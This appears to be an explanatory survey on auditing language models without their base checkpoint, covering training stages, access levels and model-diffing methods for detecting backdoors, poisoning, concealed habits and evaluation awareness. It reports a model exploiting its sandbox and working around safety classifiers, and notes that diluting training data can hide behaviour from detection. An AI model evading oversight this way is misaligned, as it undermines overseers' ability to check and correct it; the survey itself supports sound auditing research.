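# Auditing deployed AI models when the base checkpoint is withheld or unavailable

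## What is a base checkpoint, and what does an auditor see without it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and they release or deploy the last one. The base checkpoint is the model after pretraining on large amounts of text and before post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

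Outside auditors, meaning research groups, companies or government institutes that test a model independently of its developer, usually work with the final model alone. That is enough for many questions, such as whether the model gives out instructions for making a weapon. Other questions are about the training itself, such as whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse, or at which stage an odd habit appeared. Answering them involves comparing the final model with an earlier checkpoint, which an auditor who has only the final model cannot do.

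### From text predictor to assistant

Few developers let outsiders follow every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. The model is first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, called midtraining, uses another 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A third stage teaches the model to handle long documents and produces Olmo 3 Base.

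Post-training then has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual form of instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model took 56 days to train, about 47 for the base stages and about nine for post-training.

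Developers can add safety measures at more than one stage of training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download, describes two such measures. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data, and during post-training it taught the models to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice. The two measures can look alike from outside, because a model that gives a useless answer about a pathogen may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. A checkpoint from before the refusal training would help an auditor tell which.

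According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches format and style. If so, most of what the base contained is still in the final model, and post-training has changed which parts of it reach the answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this by asking six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written a given German text. Laubrock compared their answers with linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 on the d′ scale of sensitivity, where zero means no ability to tell the classes apart.

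On a second task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could detect the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training fixed their answers. The results mostly fit the hypothesis with regard to how models represent the text. They also show that a base model, like a chat model, can fail to express what it represents, so an auditor who obtains a base checkpoint can't treat its answers as a reliable record of what it represents.

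Post-training also adds dispositions. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) offers models a harmless and a harmful option in each of 400 items and averages the difference between the probabilities they give to the two options. A neutral model would score about zero. The base model showed no bias, while the post-trained model leaned towards the harmless option.

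Later training stages can also undo the effects of earlier ones. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends preference training before RL, on the grounds that RL on task reward will otherwise weaken a guardrail to gain a few points of completion rate. This is engineering advice, not a measurement. If a refusal did weaken during RL, a checkpoint from just before RL would be the most direct evidence of the loss. The base checkpoint would be little help because it never had the refusal.

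The line between base and post-trained models is less clear than the definition suggests. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3 Base's midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. Any assistant-like habit in the base model may therefore have come from that data rather than from ordinary web pages.

### Base checkpoint, starting model, helpful-only model

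Each round of fine-tuning begins from a checkpoint, called its starting model, which is often not the base. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the sequence for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. SFT starts from the base, which is the checkpoint at the end of midtraining. DPO starts from the SFT model, the first round of RL starts from the DPO model, and the second starts from the result of the first. An auditor who wants to know what the second RL round did should compare the final model with the checkpoint just before that round, because a comparison with the base would also include the effects of SFT, DPO and the first RL round.

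An auditor can pick the wrong ancestor even when the weights are public. The Chinese model InternLM2 has two pretrained releases with 7 billion weights, and *Coopshift* (2026) relies on the model's documentation to identify which one the SFT version was trained from. The other release had gone through additional pretraining. A model's ancestry can also span several organisations, so whoever deploys the model may never have controlled its base. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) records that the chat model Zephyr-7B was trained from an SFT version published by a team at Hugging Face, which was itself trained from a pretrained model by the French company Mistral.

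Many papers use "base" loosely, to mean whatever model their own training began with. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, refers to the "base Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model", although "Instruct" marks a chat model that has been through Meta's post-training. The meaning is clear within that paper, but the term becomes misleading when someone cites such work as evidence of what a pretrained base would add to an audit. Much of the experimental evidence comes from researchers who took a finished chat model, fine-tuned an unusual behaviour into it and compared the two. Those comparisons are evidence about the value of having the starting model. They apply to a pretrained base only by a weak analogy, because a base differs from a final model in thousands of ways unrelated to the behaviour under study.

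Chat templates also make it harder to compare a chat model with its base. A template is a fixed format that marks the user's and assistant's turns. Chat models expect one, but base models have none. The harmlessness study could therefore run its base models only on plain text, while it tested the post-trained models with and without the template.

Unlike a base model, a helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions, but it has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that refusals contaminate tests of capability, and that using a version with minimal safety measures avoids this problem. For the pathogen question above, a helpful-only model may serve better than the base, which has never learned to answer questions reliably. However, the helpful-only model is a poor guide to what post-training as a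 whole changed, because it has already been through much of that training.

### How deep the access goes

The standard vocabulary for access comes from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapt it to AI:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, for example the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.
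- White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients (the signals that show how a small change in each weight would alter the output), including the ability to fine-tune.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and uses the model, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

Researchers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, which fits how some developers sell it, through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. The same paper lists a model's raw reasoning traces under black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat them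 as a grey-box signal. If a report describes an audit only as "grey-box", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditor could fine-tune the model or see its reasoning traces.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is too weak for rigorous audits. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so testers rely on prompts they guess to be relevant. Such testing has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. A black-box auditor also cannot study a model separately from the filters around it.

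None of these terms specifies which checkpoint the auditor is examining. Charnock and colleagues, who also propose three overall access levels, list this separately: their black-box methods include sampling from versions of the model "from various points during training" and from a helpful-only version. An auditor could therefore have the shallowest access to every checkpoint, or the deepest access to just one. The grid below gives an example of each combination.

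| | Final model | Helpful-only model | Base or intermediate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts to a public chatbot | Ask for hazardous instructions, to gauge ability without refusals | Put the same prompts to snapshots from several points in training |
| Grey-box | Read the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens | Fine-tune it through an interface on specialist data | Read the probability the base gives to the harmless of two options |
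| White-box | Download gpt-oss-120b and inspect its activations | Search its activations for signs of deliberate underperformance | Fit a probe to the activations of Olmo 3 Base |
| Outside-the-box | Read the system prompt used in deployment | Read the developer's internal test results for it | Read records of what a pretraining filter removed |

A developer can provide the access in the top cell of the right-hand column without handing over weights. The auditor needs only an interface to an older model, which exposes less of the developer's technology than white-box access to the final one.

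### Three ways for a checkpoint to be missing

The most capable models are usually closed and available only through an interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 confirms that the company takes "snapshots" at various points in training and has a helpful-only version. Outside evaluators may receive a version that has been through harmlessness training, one that has not, or one of each. The card's general account of training is a few paragraphs long. It says that the models were trained on a mix of web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, then post-trained towards the values in a published document. In such a case, the earlier checkpoints can still exist, but the auditor lacks permission to use them, which developers may refuse for reasons of security and competition.

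Product names can mislead an auditor because products with different names can share a checkpoint. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors in the same way. An auditor who compared Fable with Mythos would learn about the safeguards but nothing about training.

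In a second case, the developer openly releases the weights of only the final model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model they use for comparison, has no released base. Anyone can inspect, alter and retrain such a model, so the auditor has white-box access with no time limit, but only to one checkpoint in the series. Related versions may also stay private. To test how dangerous malicious users could make gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned it for biology and cyberattacks, but did not release the resulting models.

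In the third case, the checkpoint has been retired or deleted. A developer that retires a checkpoint closes the interface but keeps the weights, so it can restore access later. If the checkpoint has been deleted, no later law or contract can bring it back. Charnock and colleagues stress that evaluators need continuing access to superseded models, because otherwise nobody can repeat earlier tests. This is pressing because new models are released quickly. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November.

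### Four things "verify" can mean

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Applied to a model's behaviour, this definition covers four tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

The easiest task for an auditor is to find a behaviour, because one reproducible example is enough to show that it exists. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. An auditor doesn't need an earlier checkpoint to confirm that this happened.

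Estimating a rate takes many samples that resemble real use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The samples also mislead if the model can recognise a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently when it does. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high on a measure of whether recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. To correct the measured rates, a reader would need to know how far, and in which direction, evaluation awareness shifts the behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*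 that the company gives little or no estimate of this.

Showing that a behaviour is absent is even harder. If it occurs with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that *n* clean trials exclude rates above roughly 3/*n*, so after 3,000 clean trials the rate could still be one in a thousand. This bound applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. A backdoor can activate every time a prompt contains its secret trigger and still never appear in testing, because no test prompt contained the trigger.

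The fourth task, explaining where a behaviour came from, depends most on the earlier checkpoints. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, traced evaluation awareness through four checkpoints of Olmo 3 (base, SFT, DPO and the final reasoning model). They averaged the difference in the model's activations across 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair mentions a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used the resulting direction to sort other prompts into tests and ordinary conversations. This already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models. SFT sharpened the separation, and the direction hardly changed after that. The directions from the three later checkpoints were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction), while the base direction's similarity to them was only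 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger.

With only the final model, Heidari and colleagues would have found the distinction but could not have told whether pretraining or SFT had produced it. Their result is stronger for the internal representation than for behaviour. In the smaller model, the share of answers with any sign that the model treated the prompt as a test rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after SFT, but the probe's score barely predicted which answers showed such signs.

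Comparing checkpoints in this way shows which training stage introduced a change, but not which data caused it. To identify the data, researchers can rerun the stage with some of the data altered, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* does for OLMo 2. The rerun needed the checkpoint from before midtraining, the internal state of the training algorithm at that point, and the original data in its original order, all of which the Allen Institute had published.

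## What can an auditor learn by comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint?

Heidari and colleagues could trace evaluation awareness to a training stage because they had checkpoints from before and after it. Their study is an example of model diffing, which compares the weights, activations, token probabilities or outputs of two models to find how they differ. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and usually changes the weights only slightly, so researchers hope to understand the change without understanding the whole model.

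In most of the experiments below, the auditor compares the model with the one that fine-tuning started from, rather than with a pretrained base. The experiments also rely heavily on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour so that they can check whether a method finds it. Most organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on one topic or one habit. A commercial chatbot's post-training covers a huge range of subjects, and at least one method that works well on organisms finds almost nothing in such a chatbot.

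### Comparing weights

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several large matrices of weights. To compare two checkpoints, the auditor subtracts each matrix in the reference model from the matching matrix in the final model:

ΔW = W(final) − W(reference)

A layer multiplies its matrix by a vector of activations *a*, so fine-tuning has changed the result by ΔW·*a*. The difference matrix, ΔW, can have millions of entries, too many to read individually. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input and shifts the output along one direction. The piece's singular value, σ, measures its strength.

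The rank-one energy measures how much of the change lies in that first piece:

rank-one energy = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If the singular values are 9, 1 and 1, the rank-one energy is 81/83, or about 0.98, and nearly all of the change is in one direction. If they are 3, 3 and 3, the rank-one energy is 9/27, or about 0.33, and the change is spread equally across three directions.

Real updates look much more like the second case, though they are not random. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 instruction examples. The update's rank-one energy averaged 4.2%, against 0.6% for the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

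The shape of an update reveals very little about what the training taught, and Altaf's controls count against treating a high rank-one energy as a sign of a planted behaviour. Training on instructions gave about the same concentration as training on Wikipedia articles. Preference training gave the same shape whether the preference labels were real or half of them were swapped at random. The most concentrated update, at 9.0%, came from training on text with its words in scrambled order. Altaf also tested an argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis: that post-training must be shallow because it barely changes the effective rank of the weights (a count of how many directions they use). A random update of the same size barely changed the effective rank either, even when it cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 60% to 5%.

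To learn about content, the auditor has to find out what the strongest directions do. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer while the model runs. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary conversations, then flag any input that falls outside this range. The false alarm rate falls as the number of recorded inputs grows, because a new ordinary input is no more likely than any earlier one to have the highest or lowest similarity. With *t* directions and *n* inputs, the chance that the latest one falls outside the earlier range for at least one direction is at most about 2*t*/*n*.

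Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on models with backdoors that switched off refusals when a prompt contained a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, they flagged at least 93% of the triggered completions, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, they flagged only 67%, which they attribute to trigger words ("2024" and "OpenAI") that were also common in the ordinary conversations. These are strong results for monitoring, but the method can't tell an auditor the trigger in advance, because it raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger.

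The same directions can help an auditor tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely suppresses it. Zhong and Raghunathan examined Zephyr-RMU, a model that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology and cyberattack knowledge. They removed the activations along the flagged directions and recovered 77% of the model's original score on the biology test and 39% on the cyberattack test, so much of the biological knowledge was still there. They needed no examples of the forgotten material to find the directions that suppressed it, because they had the model from before the unlearning.

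They also compared three ordinary instruction-tuned models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with their pretrained bases, which is closer to what an auditor of a chatbot would do. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe those that scored highest and lowest on each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also used emoji most often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and about 0.1% of the examples in OLMo's public post-training data were of this kind. However, political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the same data and produced no direction. An auditor can treat a direction as a lead, but can't conclude from a missing one that the training data lacked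 the topic.

#### What counts as an unusual difference?

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference between a fine-tune and its starting model amplifies it. The aim is for a backdoor's trigger to rank first. But any two fine-tunes of the same model have a lot in common. The rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the measurement reflected the starting model. The paper corrects for this by also measuring several clean fine-tunes and expressing each token's score as the number of standard deviations above their average. The method recovered nothing without this correction, which moved the trigger to the top of the ranking.

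*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole method on such references. The researchers train several models from one starting model, some only to comply with harmful requests, some only to refuse them, and some only on harmless tasks. They average the weight differences in each group, then combine the refusing and harmless averages into one non-harmful average. They fit the audited model's weight difference as a mix of the harmful and non-harmful averages, allowing no negative amounts. The score is the harmful amount divided by the total, so 0.3 harmful and 0.9 non-harmful would give 0.25.

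In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the score rose almost consistently with the share of training examples that taught harmful compliance (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992). The score also distinguished between two models trained on identical prompts when the only difference was whether the target answers complied or refused, so it wasn't only responding to the presence of harmful prompts. Four to eight reference models per group were enough.

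In Bao and colleagues' tests, their method separated harmful from non-harmful fine-tunes far better than a version of Zhong and Raghunathan's decomposition did (0.91 to 1.00, against 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance). The comparison is a little unfair, because they applied the decomposition to matrices it wasn't designed for. The more important difference is that Bao and colleagues' method requires the auditor to decide beforehand which harm to look for, and then train example models with that harm from the same starting model. Each fine-tune in the main experiment also used only 100 training examples.

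All of this assumes that the auditor has subtracted the right model. Altaf found that the main published version of the OLMo 2 1B base has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the SFT model that should descend from it, so the two do not share an initialisation. The real ancestor was in a separate branch of the release. The difference between the two unrelated models was about as concentrated as a real fine-tuning update, so an auditor could not have detected the mistake from its singular values alone. Comparing the two sets of weights directly takes little compute and would reveal the mismatch, since Altaf found similarities of at least 0.99 for true base and chat pairs.

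### Comparing activations

Activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token as the model reads a text. They show what the changed weights do on a given input, and an auditor who doesn't know what the fine-tuning was about might expect to need inputs on the right subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that almost any text will do. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

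1. Run the fine-tuned model and the reference model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the reference model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average over the samples. This gives five difference vectors.
3. Translate each vector into words. One technique, called Patchscope, gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that simply repeats tokens, replaces the last activation with a scaled copy of the difference vector, and reads off which tokens the model now predicts.
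4. Add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, which is called steering, and see where the answers drift.

One test model had learned a preference for cats from training on only sequences of numbers. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it answered about coffee for cats. A model trained on false baking advice produced "Culinary" and began to write baking manuals.

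The main test covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on bad advice in one area, such as finance, which made them misbehave more widely. Another six played a word game that required them to conceal a word, and the last was the model with a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the lens results and tried to identify what each organism had been trained on. A second language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or 5 required specific details.

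| Agent | Queries allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The black-box agent in this test also had the reference model. Each query sent a prompt to both models so the agent could compare their answers, but with fifty queries it still missed most of the objectives. The gap between 91% and 39% therefore measures how much an auditor who has both models gains by looking inside them, not how much the auditor gains from having the earlier checkpoint.

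Nearly all of these comparisons used the chat model from which the organism was trained as the reference. Minder and colleagues also tried the pretrained base as the reference, for five false facts and two model families. The difference then included all of the developer's post-training as well as the researchers' narrow training. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. A base checkpoint can evidently serve as the reference when the narrow training came last.

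Later papers refine how auditors read the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adapts the lens to backdoor detection by estimating how the difference would change the final layer and decoding that effect instead of the difference itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains a model to describe the difference in sentences. For the word-game organisms, the most informative tokens were those of the chat template and system prompt before the user's message, so an auditor who tests only on plain text could miss some of the signal. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) adds a check similar to the clean fine-tunes above. Repeating the same post-training with a different random seed also changes the activations, so a difference between the base and post-trained models is meaningful only if it exceeds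 that variation.

### Comparing token probabilities

To compare weights or activations, the auditor needs white-box access to both models. To compare token probabilities, an interface to each model is enough, provided that it returns the probabilities. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Amplification exaggerates what fine-tuning did to the logits:

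amplified logits = tuned logits + *m* × (tuned logits − base logits)

Suppose there are only two tokens. The base model gives them logits of 4 and 0, and the tuned model gives them 4 and 1. Tuning raises the second token's probability from about 2% to 5%, a change a tester could easily overlook. With a multiple *m* of 5, the amplified logits are 4 + 5 × 0 = 4 and 1 + 5 × 1 = 6, and the second token's probability rises to 88%.

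Amplification can make rare behaviour much easier to find. When the model chooses between two tokens, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the second token by some ratio *r*, and amplification by a multiple *m* multiplies them again by *r* to the power *m*. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, *r* is 10, and a multiple of 3 raises the probability to about 9%. An auditor would then need about 32 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the token, instead of about 30,000. Because people use the tuned model rather than the amplified mixture, the auditor still has to confirm the behaviour in the tuned model and measure how often it occurs there.

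Aranguri and McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed amplification in 2025 as a way to bring out rare unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same year, has a section on amplification, so at least one developer has applied it internally. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that answers become incoherent if the multiple is too large, and that bringing out a very unlikely token may require a multiple that large.

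Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, deal with this by excluding any token less than a tenth as probable as the tuned model's most likely token. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, drops the chat template and prompts the models with only an empty string or a single word such as "The" or "In". With so little context, the base model gives no continuation a high probability, and the fine-tuning has the most influence. The researchers then generate 50 texts with a multiple of 1 and have a language model summarise what the tuned model seems to have learned.

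They tested the newer method on 20 false-fact organisms of the same kind, covering five false facts in each of four models. On a scale where 4 requires at least two exact names, numbers or procedures, it averaged 4 or more for 16 of the 20. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 overall and took about 170 times as long on the smaller models. The scale favours the newer method, since the lens was built to identify a subject, which earns only a 2. Even so, it is more useful for an auditor to know which false vote count a model was taught than to know only that its training covered Kansas politics.

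A drawback of the tenth-as-likely rule is that it would exclude the second token in the two-token example above, because that token is about a twentieth as likely as the first. Brzozowski and colleagues saw something similar in their largest model, which has 32 billion weights. Its average score rose from 3.49 to 4.36 when they dropped the rule and doubled the multiple.

The generated texts also repeatedly mentioned a fictional expert whom nobody had planted on purpose, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an archaeological chemist. The language model that wrote the synthetic training documents had invented and reused her. For four of the five false facts, she appeared in 44% of the training documents and 31% of the generated texts. For the fifth, the figures were 0.5% and 49%. Amplification can therefore show that something was in the training data,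 but how often it appears in the generated texts is a poor guide to how common it was in that data.

In Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues, both models read the same ordinary web text, by default 1,000 samples of 30 tokens each. At every position, the auditor records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. The models don't generate any text, so incoherent output is not a problem. A variant groups tokens whose logits rise together. For a model trained on both baking and programming, it produced one group about cakes, one about code and one of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

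The hardest case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had given 52 odd habits and then trained to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate", from a habit of putting chocolate into recipes where it doesn't belong, and "Kotlin", from a habit involving that programming language. Some habits showed up only on particular kinds of text. For example, a preference for colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the models processed Spanish or multilingual text. The tokens are only clues, so an auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to ask the model for recipes to check for the habit.

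In a related experiment, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied poisoned training data that makes a model insert an attacker's chosen content whenever it performs one particular task, such as writing dialogue. Sun and colleagues ran the suspect model and the reference model on prompts from 141 tasks and ranked the tasks by how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverged. They then searched the suspect model's answers on the three most divergent tasks for recurring phrases that the reference model never produced. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens were enough for the ranking, and giving the auditor hidden activations as well did not improve it.

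Three groups have found that token probabilities work as well as activations or better, at least for behaviour that researchers planted. Minder and colleagues found a hint of this too, since the words they decoded were most relevant at the last layer, right before the output. Methods differ in how much they need an interface to the older checkpoint to return. Contrastive Decoding Diffing needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary from both models, so it doesn't work if the interface returns only the top few.

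### Dictionaries of features

Another family of methods tries to list everything that changed. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, using a shared learned dictionary in which every feature has a separate vector for each model. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a feature counts as exclusive to one model if its vector is long for that model and short for the other.

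Early results were misleading. In 2025, Minder, Dumas and other researchers trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most had no recognisable meaning, and most were in fact present in both models. The usual training method penalises the total strength of the features, which can shrink a feature's vector for the base model to zero even when the base model has the concept. It can also split one shared concept into two features that each look exclusive to one model. The researchers replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and the false ones disappeared. The remaining features were easier to interpret. Several responded to requests the chat model should refuse, and others to personal questions about the model's experiences.

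A difference autoencoder is simpler and learns its dictionary directly from the chat model's activations minus the base model's. To measure how much of the change each dictionary captured, the researchers added its version of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60%. Adding what the crosscoder left out also closed 60%, so it had missed much of what affected the predictions. Choosing between such tools remains difficult because nobody has a list of what chat training changed. The survey describes a toy model with known shared and exclusive factors. Whether the two kinds of feature seemed to differ depended on the size of the dictionary and the number of factors.

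### From narrow fine-tuning to broad post-training

Minder and colleagues suspected that their traces were so clear because the model organisms had overfitted. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always making baking-related words more likely, even in the first words of an unrelated web page. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the reference model's, but only along the difference direction. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them, as expected if the bias towards the training topic were a harmful side effect.

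They then made the training data less uniform, and also applied the lens to models that other teams had trained on broader data.

| Training data | What the lens recovered |
|---|---|
| 40,000 documents about one false fact | Clear traces of the subject |
| The same, plus 4,000 ordinary web documents | Much weaker traces, down to the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B |
| The same, plus 40,000 ordinary web documents | Too little for any agent to average above grade 2 |
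| Image-and-text instructions in one field, such as biomedicine | Faint traces, which still gave an agent with no queries an advantage over the black-box agent |
| A developer's full chat training | No clear difference from the baselines |

The last row, which compares the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, is the closest case to a commercial chatbot. The only possible sign of what the training was about was a set of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", at one position in Qwen. This result is weaker evidence than the others because Minder and colleagues had neither the developers' training data nor a precise description of what to look for. A method that searches for "the subject" of the training may also be unsuitable when the training had thousands of subjects.

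Diluting the training data with ordinary data made the traces fainter, but the models also learned the false fact less firmly. This loss was largest in Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller in the other two models. Someone could therefore hide a behaviour from this method by adding ordinary data, often without weakening the behaviour much.

Token probabilities hold up better under dilution. Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with up to two parts ordinary data to one part fine-tuning data, and at every ratio Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and helped the agent more. Sun and colleagues poisoned only 1% to 5% of their training set, although the rest was small and covered just 20 tasks. Their detection score rose with the strength of the attack, so they were most likely to miss poisonings that seldom worked.

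Brzozowski and colleagues also went beyond the false-fact organisms by training a small Llama model on four published sets of reasoning questions. They could still identify each set when they mixed all four. However, this mix is much simpler than a full post-training mix, and comparisons of complete chat training have so far produced much more general results, such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji or features for refusal in Gemma. These findings were true and sometimes new, but nobody had hidden the properties they described.

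### What a frontier model's base checkpoint would add

The best results above come from auditors who had the model exactly as it was before one narrow change. The difference between a frontier model and its pretrained base, however, contains everything the developer did after pretraining: instruction following, tone, refusals, tool use, and long reasoning learned through RL. The effects of RL are among the least understood of these, and *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* describes the picture for RL as "less settled". An unwanted habit acquired partway through this training would be a small part of the difference, and no experiment here shows that an auditor would find it without knowing what to look for.

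In Minder and colleagues' test with pretrained bases, the agent did as well as before, but the researchers had added the false facts last, with undiluted data, and the effect was strong enough to mask that of the chat training. This setup resembles some real cases, such as a company fine-tuning an open chat model on propaganda, but it is a poor model of a habit that emerges during a developer's own post-training, among millions of other examples.

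An auditor looking for an unknown change will probably learn more from the checkpoint saved just before the last round of training than from the base, as with OLMo 2's second RL round. For the same reason, it is useful to compare each release with the previous one when the newer model was made by training the older one further.

The base checkpoint is more useful when the auditor already has a specific question. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether particular knowledge remained after unlearning, and Heidari and colleagues examined when a particular distinction arose. Both studies needed the model from before the change, but the many unrelated changes did not matter much because the researchers knew what they were measuring.

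A comparison that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there, because added training data easily erases the traces. The models tested were also much smaller than frontier models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and researchers had planted its habits in a finished chat model. An obvious next experiment, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* lists as future work, is to compare snapshots from before and after a developer's own safety training without telling the auditors what the training was for.

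## What can be found from the final model alone?

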